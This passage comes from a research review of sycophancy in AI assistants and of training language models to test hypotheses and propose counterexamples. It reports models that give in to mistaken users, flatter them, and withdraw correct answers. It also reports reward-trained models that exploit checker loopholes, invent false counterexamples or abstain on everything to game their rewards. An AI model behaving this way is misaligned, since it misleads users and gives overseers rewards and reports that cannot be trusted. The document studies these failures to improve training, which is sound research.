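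Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

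Next, they had a model write several replies to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies produced more agreement where the scores favoured agreement, and less where they favoured correction. This is what the theory predicts, and it means the same reward model can make an assistant more honest about one question and more sycophantic about another.

Training on comparisons can increase sycophancy even when no user's approval is involved. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after imitation training and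 32 percent of the time after training on comparisons of preferred and rejected replies.

Other language models had written those replies, and users did not choose which ones were preferred. The preferred replies did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones did. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time.

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that wrote the replies. In half of the data, a large model had written every preferred reply and a small one every rejected reply, and the large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often. Training on this kind of data alone produced a model that gave in 35 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. Removing the 60,000 pairs most closely linked to the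 behaviour made little difference. A developer who stops using thumbs-up data could therefore still train an assistant to withdraw good counterexamples, even if no example in the data looks suspicious.

Some sycophancy appears before any training on preferences. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Models that had learned only to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But these models mostly kept their answers when a user objected afterwards. Giving in to objections appeared later, by the end of imitation training. In one family, Tülu 3,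 preference training reduced it.

Both kinds matter for counterexamples. If a user states her hypothesis and then asks about 2-4-7, the hypothesis may influence the assistant's verdict. If the assistant still says that 2-4-7 fits, she may object, and the assistant may retract its answer. An assistant that regularly contradicts its users will hear many objections.

The experiments give a rough idea of how large e could be. If the user challenges every surprising verdict and the assistant gives in as often as OLMo 3 did, her average wait for a refutation that the assistant doesn't withdraw rises from 8.7 tests to about 10 after imitation training, and to about 13 after preference training. Assistants can give in much more often when the user names another answer. Yao and colleagues found that fully or partly trained assistants then switched on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had been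 getting right. Those rates could apply here because, in a puzzle with only two verdicts, objecting to "fits" amounts to naming the other one. The average wait would then be at least 22 tests.

These figures come from multiple-choice questions and mostly from models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants. They also varied widely between models. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of the answers it held most firmly, while other assistants gave up nearly all of theirs. Evidently, training an assistant does not inevitably make it give in.

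### Counterexamples that would please users

If developers reward counterexamples but let users' ratings decide which ones score well, the assistant has to contradict people and please them at the same time. Sharma and colleagues observed something close to this when they asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and math solutions. The comments were kinder when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and harsher when the user claimed to dislike it, although the text was the same. This shows that assistants already adjust their criticism to the user's feelings, though it doesn't prove that approval caused the difference.

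We can only infer how approval would change the choice of counterexamples. It would probably favour those that leave most of the user's belief intact. A user who believes that all mammals bear live young can hear about the platypus, add "except the platypus", and feel that she was nearly right. She may like that better than an example that makes her start again. In the number puzzle, near misses such as 2-4-7 would win approval because they require only a small change to her idea. But a near miss can lead her to swap one wrong rule for another, so approval could favour the counterexamples from which she learns least.

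An assistant can also please users by refuting beliefs they would be glad to lose. A user who writes "I always do badly in interviews" will probably welcome a reminder of one that went well, but a user who writes "my business plan can't fail" will be less pleased to hear about a similar business that failed. Cheng and colleagues point out that an assistant can contradict a user and still flatter her, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you". A developer who only counted disagreements would score this reply as a success.

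The assistant could also please her twice, by offering a counterexample and then withdrawing it. She would feel that the discussion had been rigorous and still keep her hypothesis. Models do withdraw correct answers. When Sharma and colleagues challenged correct answers from Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic assistant, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Whether a model would still do this after training on counterexamples depends on whether the reward covers the whole conversation or only the reply that contains the counterexample.

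Approval can also encourage invented counterexamples, because some users enjoy a challenge. Somebody who writes "try to break my theory" will find abstention dull, even when the theory is correct. Suppose an assistant invents counterexamples to 5 percent of correct theories, and raters who can't check them prefer them to abstention 60 percent of the time. With the same strength of training as before, the assistant ends up inventing counterexamples to 29 percent of correct theories. These numbers are made up, but the assumption about raters has some support, since people in the experiment on misconceptions sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood to an explained correction.

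Rewarding approval could thus train the assistant to protect one user's wrong hypothesis and undermine another user's correct one. Average ratings would look good in both cases. The number of counterexamples might also look good unless someone checked whether they were true.

### Approval from people who know the outcome

One reply is that user approval contains real information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and few developers would want to ignore it. Evidence from Shapira and colleagues largely supports this view. They found that pursuing the reward made the model less sycophantic on the 60 to 70 percent of questions where the reward models did not favour agreement.

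Sharma and colleagues found a similar result with a model they had instructed to defend misconceptions. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the model's best replies made them more truthful overall. But when the reward model chose the best of 4,096 replies on the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of its choices were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent for a judge that always preferred the truth.

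Better-informed raters should narrow this gap, and they needn't be the people who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may prefer agreement either because it seems kind or because she shares the mistake. She is especially likely to share it if she wrote the question. They therefore conjecture, but do not test, that training on users' ratings of their own conversations produces more sycophancy than training on other people's ratings. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons are a particularly poor source of rewards for counterexamples, because users would be rating responses that challenge their own hypotheses.

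Experts can help too, but only if developers act on what they report. The GPT-4o testers noticed that something was off, mostly in the tone and style, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The developers gave more weight to favourable ratings from users than to the testers' concerns.

Another option is to ask the same user for a rating later. A commuter who believes that her train is always late on Mondays may dislike a counterexample when she reads it and be grateful for it a month later. Her later rating reflects what happened as well as how the reply made her feel. Developers don't need to wait for that rating when software can check the rule, but for many everyday questions the outcome may be the best check available.

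Even a modest number of delayed ratings could change the direction of training. Suppose that raters who don't know the outcome prefer an endorsement of a mistaken hypothesis 60 percent of the time, and that raters who do know it prefer the endorsement only 10 percent of the time. If a share k of the raters know the outcome, the overall preference for the endorsement is

$$0.6(1-k) + 0.1k = 0.6 - 0.5k,$$

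which falls below one half once k exceeds 20 percent. The figures are again invented. They show that not every rating has to be well informed, but also that a few informed ratings among thousands of immediate ones would be too few to matter, unless developers gave them extra weight.

Waiting before asking for the user's approval helps only if events reveal the mistake in the meantime. A user who dropped a correct hypothesis because of an invented counterexample may never return to it, so she may never discover that the assistant misled her. The manufacturer who wrongly believes that only television commercials sell her products will see her commercials keep working, so if the assistant agreed with her, she would still approve of its advice a year later.

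## What language models gained from looking for falsifying tests

Researchers have also given rule-discovery tasks to language models. In most of these experiments a program returns the verdicts, so nobody's approval affects them. Researchers can also retrain a model and run the task again to find out directly whether better testing can be taught.

### The 2-4-6 task with a model as the participant

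Jhaveri and colleagues put together groups of four rules and chose starting triples that fit all four. The triple (−9, 55, −71), for example, fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". Any of the four could be the hidden rule, so the model has to test other triples to find out which. Four groups, five triples per group and four possible hidden rules per triple made 80 test games.

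In each game, the model guessed the rule, proposed a triple, was told whether the triple fit the rule, and guessed again, for 45 rounds. It was not told whether its guesses were right. The researchers counted a game as solved if any guess matched the hidden rule, even if the model later dropped that guess, which is a more generous measure than a discovery rate.

The study tested eight models, three of them both with and without *reasoning* (the long working-out that some models write before they answer), which made eleven configurations. Without advice on strategy, success rates ranged from 6 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reasoning off, to 73 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o ran 45 tests per game, but it solved nine of the 80 games, all with its first guess, before it had tested anything.

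The researchers then tried two prompts based on the human experiments. One told the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. The other asked for two rules, DAX and MED. In the six configurations with reasoning, average success rose from 42 percent to 55 percent with the opposites prompt and 57 percent with the two-rule prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues report an overall rise from 42 to 56 percent, but that figure covers only these six configurations. In the five configurations without reasoning, the opposites prompt raised average success from 19 to 25 percent, while the two-rule prompt, which had helped people so much, lowered it to 13 percent. Both of these changes were statistically significant.

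The opposites prompt also ended with an instruction to test triples that "both confirm and contradict your current idea", so its success can't show whether the model benefited from thinking of opposites or from simply being asked for contradictions.

### Whether negative tests caused the success

Across models and prompts, a higher incompatible-to-compatible ratio went with more success. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that models discover more rules when they have less confirmation bias. But some of their own results don't fit this explanation. The clearest come from the three Qwen3 models that they ran both ways:

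| Model | Success, reasoning off | Success, reasoning on | Ratio, reasoning off | Ratio, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Turning reasoning on made all three models more successful, even though their ratios fell by more than half, which means they became more biased by Wason's measure. They presumably drew better conclusions from the verdicts they received.

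The ratio could also rise without any gain in success. The two-rule prompt raised it from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, but success went from 21 to 20 percent. In a shorter version of the task, the researchers listed 12 possible rules and told the model that all were equally likely. The opposites prompt then doubled the ratio for Qwen3-14B, from 0.87 to 1.91, but success stayed at 79 percent. Qwen3-32B's ratio also doubled, and its success rose by two points. Jhaveri and colleagues think this version was too easy for strategy to matter much. They may be right, but the results also suggest that much of the difficulty in the full task is thinking of the right rule.

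The way the researchers calculated the ratio adds to the doubt. A solved game contributes only the tests before the first correct guess, while an unsolved game contributes all 45. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, about 94 percent of the tests behind the ratio came from games it failed. A model that fails to produce a better guess may keep proposing triples that fit its last one until the game ends, in which case the low ratio is a result of failure rather than its cause. When the researchers separated solved from unsolved games, the ratio was higher in solved games for four of the six reasoning configurations and lower for the other two.

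The hidden rules also varied widely in breadth. "At least one odd number" covers seven eighths of the possible triples, and "all cube numbers" covers about one in 11,000. Suppose the hidden rule is "all cube numbers" and the model, having seen (−27, 8, 27), guesses "exactly two odd numbers". The positive test (1, 2, 3) would refute that guess at once, because 2 and 3 are not cubes, but the test would still count as a sign of confirmation bias.

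The prompts caused the improvement in the reasoning models, because the same models played the same games with and without them. How the prompts helped is still uncertain, since telling a model to reverse a feature also gives it a new rule to consider, as training in opposites seemed to do for people.

### Training a model on better tests

Because a prompt works only while it is present, Jhaveri and colleagues used imitation training to make the behaviour permanent. A "teacher" model played 1,600 games with other rules, and the researchers collected its 72,000 test turns, each with the reasoning behind it. They then trained a "student" model to reproduce those turns. The best teachers were given the opposites prompt, but the student received only the ordinary instructions, so it had to learn to test that way without the prompt. The training data left out the teacher's guesses and included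 games that the teacher never solved.

| Student | Teacher | Success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | itself, with the opposites prompt | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, ordinary instructions | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with the opposites prompt | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | itself, with the opposites prompt | 64% | 0.33 |

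The bottom row is the best evidence for the training proposal so far. Qwen3-32B learned from no model stronger than itself, and after training it did about as well without the prompt as it had with it. The same method gave Qwen3-8B a smaller gain, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

In the third row, copying a larger model that had no special instructions doubled the small model's success, although its ratio did not change reliably (p = 0.18). More than half of the small model's rise from 21 percent to its best result, 59 percent, may therefore come from imitating a more capable model rather than from learning to look for refutations.

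The researchers next tested the trained models on a causal puzzle. A machine turns on when certain objects are on it, and the player has to find out which objects matter and whether the machine needs at least one of them, exactly one or all of them. Qwen3-32B solved 57 percent of these puzzles before its training on number rules and 77 percent afterwards. None of the trained versions of Qwen3-8B improved significantly. Giving the untrained Qwen3-32B an opposites prompt written for the puzzle raised its score to 86 percent, so a developer who can recognise such tasks in advance may not need the training.

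They also tested the models on competition mathematics. When a model answered a problem wrongly, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. On AIME 2025, an American competition for school students, the untrained Qwen3-8B eventually solved 33 percent of the problems and the trained one 60 percent. On a harder set, Beyond AIME, the figures were 30 and 40 percent. Both gains were narrowly significant (p = 0.039 and 0.041). Qwen3-32B went from 73 to 80 percent on AIME 2025 and from 52 to 54 percent on Beyond AIME, but chance could easily produce differences that small.

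The larger model improved on the causal puzzle and the smaller one at mathematics, but neither improved significantly on both. The larger model had less room to improve at mathematics, but the results are still patchy evidence for a single general skill of testing one's own ideas.

A model could also score higher on the mathematics test just by being more willing to change its answers, because the researchers told it that an answer was wrong only when the answer really was wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues did not test whether the trained models gave in to false objections more often, so a developer who copied their method would need to check.

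### Word categories and poor hypotheses

Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced numbers with word categories. In one of their games, the model sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and the hidden rule is "animals". It then proposes three more things at a time and is told whether all three fit the rule. It has 20 turns, can guess the rule on any turn, and is told whether each guess is right.

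The researchers drew the starting examples from a narrow category inside the hidden one, in this case vertebrates, so a model's first guesses tend to be too narrow, as in Wason's task. A model that guesses "vertebrates" has to test something like an ant to find out whether the hidden category is broader.

Twelve models played 100 games each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule most often, in 75 percent of games, and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano least often, in 12 percent. Models whose tests were more often positive found fewer rules, with a rank correlation of −0.78. An equation the researchers fitted to all 1,200 games implies that a typical model would succeed about 88 percent of the time if it made only negative tests and about 10 percent if it made only positive ones.

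This strong relationship is partly a product of the design. For all but one of the models, H lay inside T on more than half of the turns, and on those turns a positive test could not refute H. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that negative tests are always better. Their result shows that models that rarely make negative tests do badly where negative tests are needed. The correlation could easily reverse in a set of games where the hypotheses were too broad.

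The measurements also have a weakness, because a separate copy of each model judged that model's games. The copy gave the verdicts and labeled each test as an attempt to confirm or to falsify. For most models, a human annotator agreed with 85 to 95 percent of the verdicts, and the errors found made little difference to success. But the annotator did not check the labels, and the correlation depends on them.

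The lost games show problems that negative testing cannot fix. GPT-5.2-Chat's hypotheses partly overlapped the true rule, with neither containing the other, 27 percentage points more often in games it lost than in games it won. Models also drifted into guesses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92 percent of the games it lost. Lost games run longer, which leaves more time for odd guesses, but a model that is considering spelling rules is unlikely to reach a rule like "animals" by testing more of them.

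Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, chose tests that refuted its current hypothesis on 59 percent of turns, the highest rate of any model, but GPT-5.2-Chat found more rules with a rate of 50 percent. Similarly, most of Cowley-Cunningham's participants rejected Peter's hypothesis, but few found the true one.

### Finding the evidence and using it

An earlier benchmark suggested that choosing tests and drawing conclusions from them are different skills. *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gave models 50 hidden rules about three numbers, with up to 30 tests and one guess per rule. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of the rules using an average of 16 tests per rule, while OpenAI's o1-mini found 13 using 12. Banatt and colleagues credit Claude with gathering more evidence and o1-mini with making better deductions.

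Scores have risen a lot since then, though they depend heavily on the rules. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, used the card game Eleusis, in which players work out a secret rule by seeing which cards the dealer accepts. GPT-5.2 eventually solved 95 percent of its rounds, which used rules such as "only red cards" and "alternate odd and even ranks". But the models were badly overconfident. When they rated their confidence in a rule at 80 percent, they were often right only about 20 percent of the time. Louapre did not analyse whether they chose cards to confirm their guesses.

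*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of where models go wrong. The researchers gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, a series of simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. A model could raise, lower or block a gene and watch the effect on three visible traits. Then it had to name the fault. Because the researchers had built the organisms, they could calculate which experiments would distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation.

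The models chose such experiments 24.1 percent of the time, barely more often than random choice (19.2 percent). But they ran so many experiments that 91 percent of sessions included at least one of this kind. In those sessions, they named the right fault only 30 percent of the time. One model tested the hypothesis that a gene called G008 was at fault in three ways, and all three results fit the true fault better than G008. It then ran 14 more experiments and gave G008 as its answer.

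To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues showed models the records of finished investigations. Given two possible causes and what each one predicted for every experiment, the models picked the right cause 88 to 100 percent of the time. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 percent. The models could recognise a refutation when given the predictions, but they often could not work out the predictions themselves.

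In a number puzzle, anybody who believes the rule is "increasing by 2" can see at once that it excludes 2-4-7. It is much harder to work out what a faulty gene would do to a network of 20 genes, or what a business plan implies about next year's sales. A model trained only on puzzles where predictions are easy may get little practice at working out what a hypothesis predicts, which is the step that fails most often elsewhere.

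Models that had both raised and lowered the faulty gene, a pattern that resembles training in opposites, named it correctly 71 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for those that had changed it in only one direction. But Gogleva and colleagues point out that a model that has already identified the right gene as a candidate will probably test it more thoroughly.

Agents that search documents can also find contrary evidence without using it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two agents, one of which had received a wrong answer at the start. Both opened documents containing evidence against that answer, but they reached different answers.

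*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) comes closest to giving a model counterexamples. The player sees pictures of coloured blocks and pyramids, builds new scenes to test a hidden rule, and then guesses the rule. After a wrong guess, the program shows a randomly chosen scene on which the guess and the true rule disagree. Even with these counterexamples, the best agents built on general-purpose models won only about 36 percent of 28 games. People won 73 percent, but they played only six of the games. Part of the agents' trouble was reading the pictures, since the best of them won 59 percent when the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions. The study has no version without counterexamples, so it can't show how much they helped.

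It did measure how informative the models' own experiments were, by estimating how much each scene would reduce uncertainty about the rule. Random scenes scored 0.39 bits on average. Scenes designed by the model-based agents scored less than 0.25, perhaps partly because the agents often repeated earlier scenes. A program that had a list of possible rules and looked for scenes that would distinguish between them scored 0.54. Choosing scenes deliberately can therefore be more informative than choosing them at random, if the chooser has good candidate rules to compare.

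### What carries over from training on puzzles

Newer, stronger models still have trouble discovering unfamiliar rules. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, without letting them write code, on puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid and has to work out which paths the hidden rules allow. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 24 percent of the levels. When the researchers told another Anthropic model, Opus 5, the rules for a separate set of these games, its score for efficient play rose from 60 to 98, where 100 roughly matches a human player. This suggests that Opus 5's difficulty was almost entirely in discovering the rules rather than following them.

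Ning and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 of these games, using reinforcement learning with a reward based on how the games turned out. The trained model improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside tests of discovery, including WILT and the number task of Jhaveri and colleagues. The same training did not improve a smaller model with nine billion parameters.

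They also tried assigning credit within a game according to which hypotheses about the rule had survived, but this did not add to the gain. In this experiment, a model became somewhat better at discovering rules without being rewarded specifically for negative tests or refutations.

Together with the imitation training results, this is reasonable evidence that developers can train a model to investigate better, and that some of the improvement carries over to tasks it wasn't trained on. The gains are clearer in larger models and modest on tasks very unlike the training games. They also come from settings where the model could propose a case and get reliable feedback. An assistant can get such feedback when it can run a program or look something up, but not for a question like the one about coffee and headaches.

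The trained models proposed tests to improve their own guesses. A model that solved a user's number puzzle could tell her the rule, and she might learn nothing about testing ideas. The triples it chose to test its own hypotheses might not help her test hers. None of these experiments measured what people learned from a model's tests, so a model's higher success rate does not show that its users would discover rules more often.

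## Choosing what to reward

A developer who wants to reward real disagreement between a user's hypothesis and the true rule still has to choose how to score it. Four scoring procedures are plausible, and each needs different information and fails in a different way.

| Target | What scoring it needs | How a model can score well without helping | How this shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any counterexample | a way to recognise the form of one | invent a case against every hypothesis | it objects to hypotheses known to be correct |
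| A counterexample that passes a check | the true verdict on each proposed case | guess every time, or exploit a gap in the check | it never abstains, or people reject cases that the check accepted |
| A valid counterexample or a correct abstention | true verdicts, and some hypotheses known to be correct | abstain whenever the problem is hard | it stops refuting hypotheses that it could refute before |
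| A better final belief | the true rule, and the user's belief before and after | announce the answer, or persuade | users do no better alone, or drop correct beliefs |

Suppose a user correctly believes that the rule is "increasing by 2". The first target rewards the assistant for claiming that 2-4-7 also fits. The second rewards neither that claim nor an honest abstention, so the assistant may as well guess. The third makes abstention the better choice, and the fourth rewards the assistant for leaving her belief alone.

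### Imitating counterexamples

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak and colleagues compared several of these choices on the same model. They collected 6,748 undergraduate theorems, mostly in algebra, and removed one assumption at a time, which often makes a theorem false. If we drop "greater than 2" from "every prime greater than 2 is odd", for example, 2 is a counterexample. For each altered theorem, a larger model wrote a short program to check whether a proposed counterexample satisfies every remaining assumption and whether the conclusion fails for it. Filtering left 4,707 false conjectures with working checkers.

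The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, imitation training on 1,000 of these conjectures and their counterexamples. On 201 new conjectures, its success rate rose from 30 to 35 percent, a gain that chance could explain. They also tested the model on 347 true theorems before and after training. When the prompt asked for a counterexample, as in training, the original model recognised 27 percent of the theorems as true. After imitation training it recognised none, in all four training runs. When the researchers asked directly whether each theorem was true, the original model called 2.6 percent of them false, and the trained model called 70 percent false.

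According to one of the true theorems, the limit of a sequence of continuous functions is also continuous if the sequence converges in a suitable way. The trained model offered the functions xⁿ between 0 and 1 as a counterexample. Their limit does have a jump, and textbooks use them to refute a similar claim with a weaker assumption about convergence. But they don't satisfy this theorem's assumption, so they don't refute it. A user who half remembered the example might well accept the objection.

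In every training example, a false statement was followed by a counterexample, so the model could imitate the examples well without checking whether a statement was true. This kind of imitation training amounts to the first target, because it rewards the model for producing something with the form of a counterexample.

The 27 percent may understate the original model's ability, because the model often ran out of space before it reached a verdict, and Zouak and colleagues counted those answers as failures. Under a looser rule, which takes the last "true" or "false" in the unfinished text, it scored 86 percent. The imitation-trained model scored zero under both rules, so the collapse is real, but it's less clear how good the original model was.

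### Why partial credit discouraged abstention

Zouak and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning, using the checkers to compute the reward. They tried two versions. One gave partial credit for satisfying assumptions and using the right format, and the other looked mainly at whether the conclusion failed. Their formulas give these payoffs:

| Reply to a false conjecture | Partial credit | Outcome only |
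|---|---|---|
| valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| the conclusion fails, but so does an assumption | 0.75 to almost 1.00 | 1 |
| the conclusion still holds | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0 |
| abstention | −0.20 | 0 |
| an expression that does not run | about −1 | −1 |

The outcome-only and partial-credit rewards both raised counterexample success to about 50 percent in the main run. Over four runs the averages were 49 percent with partial credit and 46 percent without, a difference well within the noise, so a developer could not have chosen between the rewards on these figures alone. But recognition of true theorems reached 66 percent with the outcome-only reward and 33 percent with partial credit.

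The difference in rewards explains the gap. With partial credit, an attempt that ran but failed to refute the conclusion scored between 0.10 and 0.35, while abstention lost 0.20. Even an attempt with no chance of success was therefore worth making, unless it had at least a 30 percent chance of not running. The outcome-only reward gave zero for both a failed attempt and an abstention, and subtracted a point for an expression that didn't run. Abstention was therefore the better choice whenever a coding error was more likely than a successful refutation.

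The outcome-only model also abstained on 10 percent of the *false* conjectures, compared with 2 percent for the model trained with partial credit. One of these conjectures was about numbers of the form √a + √b, and it fails for a = 1 and b = 2 because √1 is a whole number. The partial-credit model found this small counterexample, but the outcome-only model abstained.

The advantage in recognising true theorems appeared only when the prompt asked for a counterexample. When the prompt asked only whether a theorem was true, the outcome-only model averaged 75 percent and the partial-credit model 71 percent, although the partial-credit model scored higher in one of the four runs. The prompt that asks for a counterexample is the more relevant test for an assistant meant to look for them. The researchers reproduced the imitation collapse in a second small model, Gemma-3-4B, but did not test large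 models.

The second row of the payoff table is a loophole. The number 8 is not odd, but it doesn't refute "every prime is odd", because it is not prime. By the published formulas, a reply like this earned full marks under the outcome-only reward and at least three quarters under the other. Such replies made up almost none of the original model's answers, about 6 percent after imitation training, and 9 to 11 percent after reinforcement learning. Some of that rise may reflect more attempts, since the original model seldom answered in the required format. A developer could close the loophole by rewarding a reply only when every assumption holds and the conclusion fails.

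### What a checker lets through

The checkers were accurate. One of the researchers examined 177 of their decisions and agreed with 97.7 percent. Of 101 accepted counterexamples, 99 were valid. One disputed rejection involved a theorem that was still true after an assumption was removed. The model correctly abstained, but the checker marked it wrong for not giving a counterexample.

*Learning to Disprove* uses a stricter checker, the theorem prover Lean 4, which accepts a counterexample only with a formal proof. To create training data, the researchers removed assumptions from about 322,000 proved statements, producing some 575,000 candidate conjectures. One model proposed a counterexample and another wrote the proof. The researchers then trained both models on their successes and repeated the process.

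They also gave partial credit for proving that the proposed object breaks the removed assumption, as any counterexample must. If the object satisfied that assumption as well as the remaining ones, the original theorem would apply and the conclusion would hold. That proof earned 0.2 points, and proving the full counterexample earned 0.8. With this reward, the models solved 49 percent of validation problems at the first attempt, compared with 43 percent when only the full proof counted. On a separate set of 1,058 textbook problems, the models solved 222 and the best existing model solved 127.

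The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the finding that partial credit does harm. *Learning to Disprove* reports how often its models refuted conjectures, but not how they responded to true ones. Zouak and colleagues also found that partial credit did not damage refutation. They noticed the harm only because they tested true theorems as well.

A proof that Lean accepts may still prove something other than what the developer intended. The second model often proved that some other counterexample existed instead of verifying the proposed one, so the first model could receive credit for a bad suggestion. A reader also noticed a mistake in the worked example in an early draft of *Learning to Disprove*. The conjecture was that the fourteenth term of a sequence is never 523, so a counterexample needs a fourteenth term of 523. The draft instead required a fourteenth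 term that was *not* 523, and it labelled a model's answer correct when the term was zero.

Software testing offers a close parallel to the user's situation. A faulty program is like the hypothesis, a correct program is like the true rule, and a useful test is an input on which they disagree, together with the right output. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, trained a model to write such tests under different rewards:

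| What the reward paid for | Stated output is right | Input exposes the fault | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| right outputs, and inputs that expose the fault | 45% | 63% | 30% |
| only tests that do both | 68% | 48% | 30% |

Rewarding the model separately for inputs that expose the fault made it better at finding them, but it produced no more usable tests. With this reward, 55 percent of the tests stated a wrong output, compared with 32 percent with the other reward, because inputs that break programs tend to be odd cases whose correct output is hard to work out. A reader would therefore have to sort through far more bad tests to find the same number of valid counterexamples.

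Li and colleagues also made the task harder during training by looking for faulty programs that passed the model's latest tests. This raised the share of usable tests from 34 to 37 percent in their larger model and made its stated outputs more accurate. An assistant could similarly practise on wrong hypotheses that its usual objections fail to refute.

### How sure the assistant should be

A simple reward can make an assistant weigh the risk of a false counterexample. Pay it 1 point for a valid counterexample, take away c points for a false one, and give 0 for abstention. If the best case it can find has a probability p of being valid, offering it earns on average

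$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is more than zero only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The assistant should therefore offer a counterexample only if it is more than 50 percent sure when c = 1, and more than 75 percent sure when c = 3. The second target's weakness is that it doesn't penalize false counterexamples, so the threshold is zero and the assistant should always guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating such thresholds and penalties in the instructions for language model tests. It misprints the penalty for the 75 percent threshold as 2. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives the correct value, 3. With a penalty of 2, a model should answer whenever it is more than 67 percent sure.

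The cost c should depend on what happens to the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI made this choice for a model that comments on programmers' code. They count the time a programmer needs to check a comment as well as the damage from a false one. If a valid comment saves S, checking any comment costs V and a false alarm costs a further F, a comment is worth making when

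$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose a valid counterexample saves a user ten minutes, a false one wastes ten, and checking either takes two. The assistant should then offer a counterexample only if it is at least 60 percent sure that it is valid. If checking took no time, 50 percent would be enough. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some faults to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that is often wrong. They accept more false alarms from the reviewers that score other models in training, since no programmer has to read those comments.

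Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to make it abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, warned 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they could lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions, even where they got more than 10 percent wrong.

Training with the penalty worked better. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a small model trained with no penalty answered about 15 percent wrongly and almost never abstained. Training with c = 1 brought errors below 2 percent, and the model abstained on about 60 percent of hard puzzles but only 10 percent of easy ones. With c = 20, it abstained on everything. These models were answering questions rather than looking for counterexamples, but the choice between answering and abstaining is the same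 in both tasks.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can end up abstaining on everything. If it answers nearly every question at first and loses points on average, training makes answers in general less likely, including the good ones. Soon it gives so few answers that it can hardly learn which were worth giving. As it abstains more, its average reward climbs from below zero towards zero, so a developer watching the training chart would see steady improvement. In one of their experiments, it took no more than ten training steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to stop answering questions that it could still solve.

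They also found that a popular training method can silently change the threshold. The method generates several replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that one of G replies offers a counterexample and earns r, while the rest abstain and earn zero. The average is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the counterexample's adjusted score is

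$$\frac{r-r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The score no longer depends on the size of r. In groups of four, a valid counterexample scores +1.73 and a false one −1.73, whether the developer set c at 1 or at 3. Once the model abstains most of the time, it therefore learns a threshold of 50 percent, whatever the developer intended.

Che and colleagues suggest a different arrangement, in which the model always gives an answer and reports a probability q that it is right. The report earns 1 − (Y − q)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability is p, the average score is

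$$1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

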